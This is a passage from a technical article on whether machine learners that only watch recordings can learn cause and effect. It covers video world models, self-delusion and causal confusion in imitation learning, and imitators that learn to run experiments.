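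Xie and colleagues say they study visible cause and effect rather than interventions. A model could learn that shards never fly together into a vase without learning what would have happened if the hammer had missed. The subtraction also works only if people filmed both kinds of video in similar ways, because camera movement can reveal the direction of time. Wan2.2-A14B ranked highest, but a version of it that starts from a picture solved only 14% of the pairs in the Flip Test.

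### Moving a few patches

*Counterfactual world modelling* offers some evidence on the other side. It uses a network trained on ordinary video and intervenes by changing the network's input rather than a prompt.

*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) trains a network to fill in the rest of a video frame from a few small patches of it and the whole previous frame. The previous frame supplies the appearance of the scene, so the patches mainly have to supply the motion. The paper then gives the network made-up inputs and calls its output a counterfactual prediction.

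*Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) uses this to find objects in a single picture:

1. Copy a few patches of the picture into an otherwise empty second frame, shifted slightly to one side.
2. Let the network fill in the rest of that frame. If the patches lie on an object, the whole object moves with them.
3. Mark every part of the picture that moved. This gives the object's outline.
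4. Repeat with more patches from inside the outline to refine it.

To measure motion between two real frames without labelling any objects, researchers can place a coloured mark on an object in the first frame and check where the mark appears in the network's prediction of the second. *Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals* (2025) trains a function to choose the marks without labelled motion, and uses a similar procedure to find which parts of the scene become hidden.

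Networks trained only on video can contain usable physical variables, including which points belong to the same object and where each point goes. An engineer who tested these networks only by looking at the clips they generate could miss these variables.

But moving a patch differs from moving an object. The shifted patch gives the network the future position of part of the object, and the network fills in what usually goes with that. In a picture of a hand holding a cup, shifting a patch of the hand should make the network predict that the cup moves too, which is correct. Shifting a patch of the cup might equally make it predict that the hand moves, since in most footage a cup that moves like this is in a moving hand. The network would then be estimating P(hand moves | cup moves), the probability that the hand moves when the cup is seen to move, rather than the effect of setting the cup's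 position.

Camera motion causes a related problem, since everything in the frame may shift because the viewer turned her head. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* therefore proposes also giving the network recordings of head motion, which is a small step away from learning by watching alone.

### Why do the video models fail?

The starting frame contains the facts needed to solve most of the Flip Test, although it may not reveal an object's weight. Gemini 4 Argon, answering in text from that frame, solved 87% of the real pairs. When it wrote code to measure the picture, it solved 93% of them and correctly judged over 99% of the frames in the 30-position test. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 answers, so measuring was the hard part. These results don't show that a learner could get the physics from video alone, since Gemini has also learned from text.

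Another possibility is that the training objective lets the model ignore these facts. A generator has to reproduce every part of a clip, and few clips depend on whether a box sits a centimetre further left. If one clip in a thousand does, a model that ignores the box's exact position can still do almost as well on the other 999 as one that tracks it. Luo and colleagues favour this type of explanation. The patch-filling results fit it too, because changing what the network had to predict made motion easier to extract. But neither benchmark compared models trained on the same footage with different objectives, so the explanation remains a guess.

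The text prompt may also be a poor way to specify an intervention. In about half of the wrong outcomes in What-If World, something had gone wrong earlier, such as the action never taking place. A prompt is also much like a caption. A model trained on captioned video learns what footage goes with "the car brakes hard", and drivers often brake hard because something is in the way. A model that had learned this perfectly might add an obstacle to the road, which would predict the footage well but misrepresent the effect of braking.

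The prompts can't explain all the failures, because the models also failed the Flip Test, where the picture showed the intervention. But each prompt in that test named both outcomes, and a generator may handle "either stays or falls" badly. Having the models continue the picture without a prompt would settle whether this wording caused the failure.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

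A simulator would make this fairly easy to test. Suppose a mechanical finger pushes boxes towards the edge of a table. Researchers could film many pushes, record the force of each, and train a video generator from scratch on the films. They could then use it to generate many clips of each new push, varying only the force between pushes, and include pairs with identical inputs to measure chance variation.

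Training two versions of the generator on the same videos, one that receives the force in words and one that receives it as a number, would test whether the prompt is at fault. If only the second version gets the differences right, the errors came from describing the force in words.

Researchers could test whether the generator's training objective is at fault by training another network on the same films to predict only where the box ends up. If that network succeeds where the generator fails, the films contained the information but the generator's objective gave it too little weight. Researchers could also check whether they can read how far each box overhangs the edge from the generator's internal activity. If they can, they would still need to change that activity and see whether the box in the generated film now falls, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

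If every version fails, they would add films with more boxes close to the edge and more varied pushes. An improvement from the new films alone would suggest that the old ones lacked the information. If nothing helps, the result would be harder to interpret, because a larger network might have succeeded.

This experiment still leaves out confounding, as do What-If World and the Flip Test. To include it, the researchers could simulate the cook's kitchen, with the danger invisible, and train the generator on films of her ordinary evenings. They would then generate several hundred clips with stirring and several hundred without. A generator that had learned the films perfectly would show stirred sauces burning about twice as often as unstirred ones, even though stirring prevents burning.

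## What goes wrong when a learner imitates someone who knew more?

A robot could also copy the cook without predicting what stirring does. Engineers often use *behavioural cloning*, training a policy to predict a demonstrator's recorded action from the recorded observations. If the robot senses everything the cook bases her actions on, a good enough policy will do as well as she does.

But suppose the robot can't smell. It can then learn from the records only that she stirs on half of all evenings, so a robot that copies her perfectly stirs on a random half. It burns 32.5% of its sauces, compared with her 26.5%. It may also misinterpret its own stirring. Nine in ten of the evenings when she stirred were dangerous, so a model that treats the robot's stirring like hers will infer danger without evidence.

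### The prize and the frog

Ortega, a DeepMind researcher, and his colleagues reduce this second error to two boxes in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). One box holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. If Θ is the number of the box with the prize and A is the number of the box the expert opens, then:

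P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2

P(A = a | Θ = θ) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

The learner sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside. The expert opens each box half the time and finds the prize every time. While the learner is just watching, it can use this pattern safely. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The learner therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the expert knew.

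Now the learner takes the expert's place. Nobody tells it where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, using its model of the expert. If it picks box 1 and puts this choice into the same formula, it again gets a probability of 1 that it will find a prize. It would have got the same answer for box 2. In fact, it will find a frog half the time.

*Self-delusion* occurs when a sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the earlier ones, treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts that the expert it imitates would have known. For example, if the expert knew where a prize was, the expert's choice was good evidence of the prize's location, but the model's choice is not, because the model made it without that information.

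The remedy is to treat the learner's action as an intervention. This replaces the expert's rule with a coin toss, so that P(A = 1 | Θ) is 1/2 wherever the prize is:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1/2

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 1/2

The second line is the same backdoor sum as in the kitchen. The learner can still draw conclusions from what it finds, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2.

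To apply the remedy, the learner has to know the causal graph. Suppose that there is no expert, and a generous host waits for the player to choose and then slips the prize into the chosen box. The records would look exactly the same, but the arrow would point the other way:

Knowing expert: location of prize → choice

Generous host: choice → location of prize

With the host, P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 1. As with the two boxes of lamps, more records of the same kind would not show which graph is right.

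### How a delusion grows

Ortega and his colleagues also tried a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The learner has a correct model of all this but doesn't know which arm is best. It makes 20 pulls, each time choosing as it predicts the expert would.

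Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. The loss makes arm 3 three times less likely to be the best, relative to any other arm. If the learner treats the pull as the expert's, the pull also makes arm 3 six times more likely to be the best. Together they double the odds, raising the probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to 33%. If the learner treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to 8%. A learner that kept pulling arm 3 and treating the pulls as the expert's would become more and more certain that arm 3 was best, even if it never paid out.

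The paper shows three runs for each kind of learner. One deluded learner pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, another mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and the third happened to settle on the best arm. All three learners that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs are too few to show how often delusion occurs, though why it happens can be seen from the arithmetic.

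Ortega and colleagues allow two exceptions. If there is no hidden confounder, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer. This is true when the demonstrator doesn't know where the prize is either and opens boxes to find out. The delusion also matters little if the observations reveal what the expert knew, for example because the frog croaks before the learner chooses. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be like this.

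### Training with an expert on call

Their training method, *counterfactual teaching*, works as follows:

1. The engineers draw a task at random and tell the expert the hidden fact, but not the learner.
2. The learner assigns probabilities to the expert's next action and picks its own action at random using those probabilities.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the learner pays a penalty that is larger the less probability it gave to that action.
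4. The world responds to the learner's action, not the expert's, and the learner also trains on predicting this response.

The learner chooses its actions without knowing the hidden fact, so those actions carry no information about the fact beyond what the learner has already observed. Training therefore doesn't teach it to treat them as evidence. If the learner opens box 1 and finds a frog, the expert will say "box 2", which teaches the learner to switch.

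Recordings can't replace the expert, because if a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and the learner picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what is in box 2. An engineer could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in all of those the prize was in box 2. Even with recordings of every possible sequence of events, the learner would find a prize whatever it picked and would learn the same delusion again. In 2021, Ortega and his colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

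Counterfactual teaching resembles an older method called DAgger, in which an expert corrects a student in the situations the student gets itself into. DAgger addresses the small errors that lead an imitator into situations missing from the demonstrations. That problem shrinks as the imitator becomes more accurate, but counterfactual teaching addresses self-delusion, which persists however accurate the model is. With either method, the learner is no longer passive, because its choices affect what happens in training.

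### When imitation works despite hidden information

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when an imitator can match a demonstrator who knew more. They assume that the imitator has the correct causal graph but no record of how well each demonstration went. They call imitation possible if the recorded demonstrations determine a policy that matches the demonstrator's results in every model with that graph.

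Their example is highway traffic filmed by drones. The film shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also responds to. If the light also matters to how well a given acceleration works out, imitation fails:

acceleration ← tail light → performance

In one model with this graph, the driver always succeeds, but positions and speeds give no information about the right acceleration, so every imitator succeeds only half the time.

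Now suppose that the light influences the driver but affects her performance only through her acceleration:

tail light → acceleration → performance

The imitator can then match her results by copying how often she takes each action at given positions and speeds. It will accelerate at different moments from her, but this doesn't matter because nothing else depends on the light.

The graph alone guarantees that imitation is possible if and only if some set of variables that the imitator can see before acting meets the back-door criterion described earlier. The imitator should then copy the demonstrator's behaviour given those variables. If no such set exists, the particular probabilities in the records sometimes still make imitation possible.

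Matching a demonstrator is a different problem from identifying an effect. The front-door formula can give the average effect of an action despite a hidden common cause, but an imitator can't work out from an average which action suits which occasion. Zhang and colleagues describe a model with the front-door graph in which the demonstrator always succeeds and every imitator succeeds half the time. In the second highway graph, by contrast, the imitator can match the driver without learning how good any action is.

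A hidden signal is also harmless if the imitator can see enough of what causes it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who responds to horns that the recordings omit. An imitator with front, rear and side cameras can see why the other cars are honking, and can match her performance. Without the side cameras, it succeeds half the time in the paper's model, while she always succeeds.

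A series of actions is harder to imitate because the success of a later action may depend on an earlier one. Suppose a demonstrator's first action follows a hidden coin. She then sees whether that coin matches a second hidden coin, and chooses a second action that works only with her first. The imitator sees the same clue before its second action, but its first action didn't follow the coin, so it again succeeds half the time. In other graphs, a later action can make up for an unavoidable early mistake. The test therefore starts with the last action and works backwards, replacing the demonstrator's rule with the imitator's at each step.

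*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies this test to a simulated ant-like robot. The test keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities as inputs but excludes a misleading compass. With these inputs, the robot reached the goal in a medium-sized maze. All these results depend on someone supplying the right graph. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) call this a strong assumption in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

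### Relying on the wrong signal

An imitator can also fail even when it sees everything relevant. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for more than an instant, so a network trained to imitate them can predict most of the braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. When the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a network that waits for the light won't start braking.

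*Causal confusion* occurs when an imitator relies on a signal that accompanies the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, the imitator may learn to brake only when the light is on. Covering the dashboard fixes this. An extra sensor might help a learner that lacks the expert's knowledge, but it can make causal confusion worse by adding another misleading signal.

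The researchers tested this on a simulated car stuck in a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari video games. They gave some imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, it appeared as a number on the screen. These imitators either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never caught up. In Pong, the imitators with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the others did, but scored lower when they played.

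De Haan and his colleagues point to a similar result by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

| | Network sees the car's past positions | Network doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely but followed the same pattern. An engineer who tested these networks only on recordings would have chosen the one that drove worse.

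To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its input signals, then search for the right subset in one of two ways. The first is to let the network act with different subsets and favour those that earn more reward. On the valley car and the hopping robot, this method performed almost as well after tens of attempts as imitators that weren't given the misleading input, and it selected the correct signals. An existing method that also practises in the simulator needed about 1,500 attempts on the hopping robot. On two of the three Atari games, the new method completely made up for the misleading number.

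The second way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. This helped with the valley car and the hopping robot but didn't work on the Atari games. It took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the car and tens of thousands for the robot. Both ways add information that a fixed set of recordings lacks, either the learner's own trials and rewards or new answers from the expert.

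Pfrommer and colleagues need neither rewards nor further questions to the expert, but they do have to intervene by setting the starting conditions of each demonstration. They then use statistical tests to decide which signals to hide from the learner. They keep a signal if some starting condition is associated with both the signal and the expert's later actions. Under their assumptions, the method never hides a signal that the expert uses.

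### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a common form of causal confusion. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A rule that always repeats her previous action is wrong only once, when she pulls away. A network given successive frames can infer her previous action from the motion, so it can learn this rule. It can then predict her recorded actions almost perfectly, but a car that follows the rule will never start.

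In one experiment, imitators learned to control six simulated bodies using joint positions without velocities. When each action was predicted from the previous nine, the error was roughly 3 to 40 times smaller for the imitators than for the experts, so the imitators were repeating themselves far more. Some of the imitators' simulated cheetahs never started to move.

Their remedy is to train a second network to guess the expert's previous action from the imitator's internal code, while training the imitator to prevent this. The second network also receives the expert's next action, so the imitator has no reason to discard information that helps predict that action. A bottleneck further limits what the code can hold. The rewards for four of the bodies were:

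| | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second frame helped with five of the six bodies even without the remedy, because it shows how fast the joints are moving. The remedy required no new recordings or trials, only the researchers' knowledge of which signal was misleading. An expert could help more in some cases, such as the walker, where DAgger reached 2,170 with 1,000 expert answers. Wen and colleagues report that their remedy did not yet significantly improve results with image inputs, which a learner trained on video would have.

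### Showing what the demonstrator attended to

Demonstrators can also reveal, while performing the task, which signals matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked as they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. They trained imitators to predict these people's actions and to concentrate their internal activity on the parts of the picture where the people had looked. The imitators needed gaze data only during training.

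Gaze raised Atari scores by an average of 13.0% over ordinary cloning, and by 27.1% when the screen also showed the previous action. In the game Q*bert, for example, adding that number to the screen cut the clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze brought it back up to 5,840. In CARLA, gaze improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. (The 179% in the paper's abstract compares its gains with those of rival methods.)

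The advantage over methods without gaze was less consistent. One such method, which randomly hides whole objects during training, also gained 13.0% on the ordinary games, but only 11.3% on those with the misleading number. Combining it with gaze raised the gains to 21.9% and 29.3%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method isn't designed to stop an imitator from working out the previous action from successive frames. It could help with the misleading number because players have no reason to look at it.

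Suppose somebody teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands 20 centimetres to the right of a bowl. "Go to the cup" and "go 20 centimetres to the right of the bowl" both fit every demonstration, as does any average of the two. More demonstrations with the same arrangement won't separate them. But if someone then moves only the bowl by 10 centimetres, the second rule will miss the cup by 10 centimetres. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this ambiguity by letting people mark the important objects.

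In Dai and colleagues' method, the demonstrator sticks a small printed marker on a cup, for example, and says "pick up the cup". The robot learns to locate the marker in its camera images and to focus on the objects the person marked or mentioned. Software then removes the markers from the recordings, and a second round of training teaches the robot to find the same features in images without markers. Attaching the markers took people less than 15 seconds. The researchers report that their robots succeeded more often than robots trained by existing methods, especially in new arrangements, and learned more from the same amount of the demonstrators' time.

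Both methods still use recorded demonstrations, but the recordings include information that ordinary online video lacks. The methods also work only if the learner's own camera captures what matters. The robot could learn from a marker on the saucepan to watch the pan instead of the wallpaper, but the marker wouldn't show that the cook had smelled burning.

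## Can a learner that only watches learn how to experiment?

Copying the cook fails when she responds to something the robot can't sense. The robot might do better to copy someone who starts out knowing as little as it does and experiments until she learns what works. It might learn from her how to find out what stirring does in its own kitchen, although her results wouldn't tell it the answer.

### Pearl's claim and a reply

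Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argued that machine learning as then practised could not reason about actions, experiments and explanations. He concluded from the three-layer hierarchy described earlier that a system stays on the lowest layer, which he calls association, if it "optimizes some property of the observed data" without reference to the world outside the data, however sophisticated its objective.

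A network trained to predict the next action in a set of recordings seems to be a learner that only watches. Lampinen and colleagues argue that it can still learn to experiment if the recordings include interventions and the network can itself intervene after training.

They argue that the learner first copies an experimentation strategy that is sure to reveal how a system works, then copies how the demonstrator uses the results to reach a goal. On a new system, the learner's experiments give it all the information it needs to pursue the goal.

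Suppose the recordings show a woman with many closed boxes like the two described earlier. For each box, she fixes lamp X on for ten minutes and watches lamp Y. If Y stays on throughout, she uses X whenever somebody asks her to light Y. Otherwise she wires Y up directly, which takes longer. A learner that copied her could choose how to light Y on a box it had never seen. It would misjudge a common-cause box only once in 1,024 times, when the coin kept Y on for all ten minutes. The learner finds out how the new box works by fixing X, since no recording shows this and footage of the box's lamps wouldn't reveal it.

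Lampinen and colleagues' formal version assumes a finite number of variables, connected by arrows that never form a loop. The learner sees the value of every variable, and each of its actions sets one of them. The recordings cover many different causal graphs, and in each the expert intervenes on every variable before pursuing a goal. (If some variables had an effect only in combination, the expert would have to test combinations too.)

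The experiments are easy to copy because the expert follows the same list every time. Using the results is harder, since the learner must respond correctly to results unlike any in the recordings. The argument shows only that the learner will have the information it needs. Testing is needed to find out whether a real network can use that information.

### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues' first experiment uses a simulated system with five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new causal graph with new arrow strengths and noise levels. An expert program sets each variable in turn to −4 or 4 at random and observes how the others change. The simulator then specifies a variable to maximise, and the expert takes the best action given what it has observed. A network with enough memory to hold the whole episode learns by behavioural cloning to predict the expert's actions.

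In the training episodes, D never influences E, even indirectly, although the two may be correlated through a common cause. That leaves 1,277 possible graphs. In the test episodes, the network chooses its own actions, and the strongest influence on E runs through D. In the harder of two tests, setting D is the best way to raise E. Nothing in the network's design helps it apply what it learns about A to D, because each variable has its own inputs and actions.

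The network earned close to the best possible reward in both tests. This doesn't prove that it used its experiments well, because cruder rules can also earn some reward. The researchers therefore compared its goal-seeking choices with four such rules:

- Repeat the experimental action that gave the goal variable its highest value.
- Repeat the action that changed the goal variable most, but reverse the sign if the change was downwards.
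- Set the variable that has the steepest straight-line relationship with the goal variable in the observed values.
- Do the same after controlling for all the other variables.

The first two rules can fail because the simulator shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose that, ignoring noise, C is 1.5A + 1.1B before shrinking. If one experiment happens to set A to −4 and another sets B to 4, C falls to −6 × 0.2 = −1.2 in the first and rises to 4.4 in the second. Both rules would therefore set B to 4, even though setting A to 4 would raise C to 6.

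The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched any of the four rules, in training and in both tests. In a simpler version with purely linear effects, the rules came closer to the expert, but the network still matched the expert somewhat better. A network trained on linear systems earned over 75% of the best possible reward in nonlinear ones.

The researchers tested whether the network needed to intervene at test time by removing the experiments from both training and testing. Some networks went straight to the goal, while others first watched the system run by itself. Both kinds did much worse than the original network, even on the types of graph they had trained on, though those that watched first did better than those that didn't. The original network had learned how to experiment from recordings, but it still had to intervene in each new system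 to learn about it.

The network also needed variety in its training. When further restrictions cut the number of training graphs to 428, it generalised less well, and with 195 it did so poorly and overfitted. More recordings of the same graphs probably wouldn't have helped, because the network never had to train on the same episode twice. But the restrictions also prevented some variables from ever affecting others. In the smallest set, for example, only B and C could affect E. So the network may have needed more graphs, or just graphs in which more of the variables affected one another.

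### Choosing what to test

Testing every variable soon becomes impractical, and scientists usually have some idea which ones might matter. A second version of the experiment has ten variables, but only five matter in any episode. A cue marks those five, and the expert tests only them.

There are 252 ways to choose five variables from ten, and the researchers kept some of these sets out of the training data. They also left out some kinds of influence, as before. When the cue marked a new set, the network soon learned to test each marked variable once and none of the others. It then used the results to reach the goal, and again matched the expert much more closely than it matched the simpler rules.

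This is a limited kind of scientific judgement, because the cue showed the network which variables mattered and the expert never used the result of one experiment to choose the next.

### Explanations

A third group of tasks uses pictures instead of lists of numbers. The network moves around a room of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features matters, and the network isn't told which. Picking up an object earns a reward only if the object is the odd one out in that feature.

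The network first gets three practice trials with a magic wand that can change an object's features. For example, the network can turn one object into the only square, pick it up and see whether it gets a reward. If it does, shape is the feature that counts. In the final trial there is no wand, and the room contains a different odd one out for each feature. The expert in this task does respond to its results, since it stops testing other features once it has found the right one.

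The network did as well with new combinations of features as with the ones it had trained on, which Lampinen and colleagues don't find particularly surprising. In a harder test, it had to change one object and then pick up a different one. For instance, if there are two red objects and two blue ones, turning one red object blue makes the other the only red one. The training episodes required this trick for at most two of the three features, but the network also succeeded when all three required it.

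During training, the network also had to predict explanations that came with the recordings, such as a sentence stating that shape was the feature that counted and that this object was the only square. Networks that copied the same expert without predicting explanations were much worse at learning these tasks and at generalising.

Explanations helped even when the networks could not tell from the recordings which feature mattered. In a separate experiment, the rewarded object was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so all three features fitted every recording equally well, just as two rules fitted every demonstration with the cup and the bowl. The researchers trained some networks to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, others only colour, and others only texture. They then tested the networks on groups in which a different object was the odd one out for each feature.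 The networks almost always chose the object that stood out in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

The networks could not have checked these explanations against the recordings. If colour had been the feature that counted, the networks with explanations about shape would presumably still have chosen by shape. Like the assumptions used to identify an effect from observational data, an explanation can settle a question that the data leave open, but the answer is reliable only if the explanation is correct.

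An explanation might also reveal a confounder. If the cook says "it's catching" whenever she smells burning, and only then, a viewer with the sound on can record when the food is starting to burn and adjust for it. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this use of explanations, and real cooks probably mention only some of their reasons.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) gives weak evidence that bare records of experiments are harder to learn from. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, had to work out how three types of hidden system behaved. It did worse when given a record of interventions and their results than when it chose the interventions itself. But the record also left out the reasoning behind the interventions, so it's unclear whether the missing reasoning or the lack of choice made the difference.

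### What is left of Pearl's claim?

These experiments are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The expert's recordings are interventional data, and the network learns about each new system by intervening in it. The network never infers the effect of an intervention from observational data alone. Pearl's framework also accepts the results of controlled experiments as data.

But the experiments do undermine Pearl's inference from the hierarchy that every system that optimises a property of recorded data is limited to association. Behavioural cloning optimises such a property, and it produced a network that experiments and uses the results correctly in causal graphs it has never seen. Pearl was right that changing the objective isn't enough to get beyond association. The contents of the recordings and the learner's ability to act afterwards matter much more.

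Someone who agrees with Pearl could object that the network has merely learned which action goes with which experimental results. Pearl wanted machines to have a representation from which they could derive answers to causal questions in general, and this network can only output its next action. The comparison with the four rules suggests that the network isn't using only the simplest associations, but it doesn't show how the network works internally. The objection may not matter to an engineer who only wants good actions in new systems.

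### When the demonstrators don't explore

An earlier study of imitators, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), had a much less encouraging result. It used a simulated *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Some detectors need one blicket and others need at least two. A learner can try combinations of three objects before taking a quiz on which of them are blickets. It gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong one, so a perfect score is 3 and guessing should average about 0.

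The researchers trained two kinds of imitator on recordings of programs that either acted at random or had already learned the task by trial and error. One was an ordinary behavioural clone. The other was a decision transformer, a network that also takes earlier observations, actions and rewards into account. Their average scores were:

| Source of the recordings | Behavioural clone | Decision transformer |
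|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Random actions, with 5 forced steps of exploration | −0.16 | 2.06 |
| Random actions, with 10 forced steps | 0.14 | 2.16 |
| Random actions, with 15 forced steps | 0.04 | 2.37 |
| Four programs trained by trial and error | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.74 |

The clone failed no matter what it copied. Kosoy and colleagues explain that it chose actions based only on its current observation, but the right action also depended on the kind of detector. It would have needed to remember its earlier trials to know which kind it had. Lampinen and colleagues' network had a memory for this purpose.

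The decision transformer could also use earlier trials, but it did well only when the recordings contained enough of them. Without forced exploration, a program acting at random starts the quiz within one step half the time and within five steps 97% of the time. Programs trained by trial and error could also start the quiz too early.

This is weak evidence against the two-stage argument, because each unsuccessful imitator lacked either a memory or recordings with enough experiments. Programs that learned by trial and error also did badly on detectors whose rules had been left out of the programs' training, though Kosoy and colleagues caution that there may have been too few rules to learn from.

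*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared recordings with and without exploration more directly. The researchers recorded programs learning many tasks by trial and error, from their first attempts until they were skilled. One network learned to predict each action in these recordings from the history before it, including the rewards. Another learned only from recordings of programs that were already skilled. The researchers then gave both networks new tasks without changing their connections further, so the networks could improve only by using their memory of recent attempts.

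In one task, a player has to find a hidden goal in a dark room of 81 squares, given only its own position. A program that has mastered a room goes straight to the goal, so its recordings never include a search. In most of the tasks, the network that copied skilled programs failed to explore. It also risked self-delusion, because its demonstrators' routes depended on goals that were hidden from it. The network that copied learning histories searched for the goal, remembered where it was and improved faster than the programs it had copied.

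A harder task requires the player to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of locations appeared in training, but the network that copied learning histories still performed almost optimally on mostly new combinations. In tests of different memory lengths, a network needed to hold two to four whole attempts in memory to learn a nearly optimal method.

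The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' study gathers the information it needs during the recording, while the skilled programs in Laskin and colleagues' study already had it before recording began. Recordings of a beginner who has to search for information may therefore teach experimentation better than recordings of a master who already has it.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar benefit for world models. The further the demonstrators departed from pure goal-seeking, the smaller the models' errors tended to be in unfamiliar conditions (correlation −0.48). More exploration also led to more accurate causal graphs. The correlation between errors in the graphs and errors in the world models was 0.59, but it fell to −0.01 once the researchers held the amount of exploration fixed. Exploration was a common cause of both improvements,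 and giving the world models a graph didn't help them.

### Getting exploration from ordinary demonstrations

Engineers can also get some exploration from recordings in which nobody explored. Suppose 95% of demonstrators reach for a red cup and 5% for a blue one. A model that copied them perfectly would need about 20 attempts on average to try both cups, because its choices don't depend on what it has already tried.

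Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, trained a network on demonstrations with two added inputs. One was a set of situations from other demonstrations, which stood in for past attempts. The other was a score for how far the current demonstration went beyond those situations. After training, they gave the network its own past attempts and set the score high. A network that had already reached for a red cup, for example, would be more likely to reach for a blue one.

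Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method in simulated household scenes, where a robot had to try different tasks until it happened to complete the one they had in mind. The method needed between a third and a half as many attempts as ordinary cloning. They also gave a real robot arm five attempts to touch both of the objects in front of it. The arm succeeded about 40% more often with the method than with ordinary cloning, though there were only 24 trials of each.

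This network learned from the demonstrations which actions were reasonable, but its engineers had to give it the goal of trying something new. Experimenting also involves repeating actions and keeping everything else the same while comparing two of them, and the network had no incentive to do either.

Even a learner that copies a good experimenter may stop exploring too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on records of an algorithm playing slot machines with several arms. The algorithm favours arms that have paid well and arms it has rarely tried. On average, the trained models did about as well as the algorithm, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than before training to stop exploring early and fail badly as a result. Models trained by trial and error had the same weakness, so passive learning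 doesn't seem to be its only cause.

### Which recordings meet the conditions?

Lampinen and colleagues' five-variable experiment met four favourable conditions. The expert was nearly optimal, and the recordings included its actions. Its experiments were unconfounded, because it chose them without regard to any hidden cause. And the network could later take the same actions itself. Other kinds of recording meet these conditions to different degrees, and the entries below are rough judgements rather than measurements:

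| | Shows skilled experimenting | Records the actions | Experiments are unconfounded | Learner can act later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-variable experiment** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Laboratory logs** | Usually | Usually, as settings and quantities | Yes, if researchers randomised or followed a fixed plan | Only with similar equipment |
| **Tutorials** | Seldom, because the presenter already knows what works | Partly, through narration | Seldom, because presenters respond to what they see and smell | Yes for many people, but harder for a robot with a different body |
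| **Ordinary internet video** | Occasionally, when people tinker | No | Rarely | As for tutorials |

Laboratory logs come closest of the three. Their main weakness may be selection, since researchers might not keep full records of abandoned experiments. Tutorial presenters often explain their reasons, but they resemble the skilled programs that went straight to the goal. A video of someone baking the same cake with three kinds of flour would teach more about experimenting than a video of a professional baking it perfectly.

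Lampinen and colleagues, who also tested a language model on the object task, mention descriptions of debugging as another source of interventional data. These may meet the conditions even better than laboratory logs, because a programmer can change one line and run the program again while keeping everything else the same. The record can then contain the exact change and its result. A learner with a computer can run the same kind of test.

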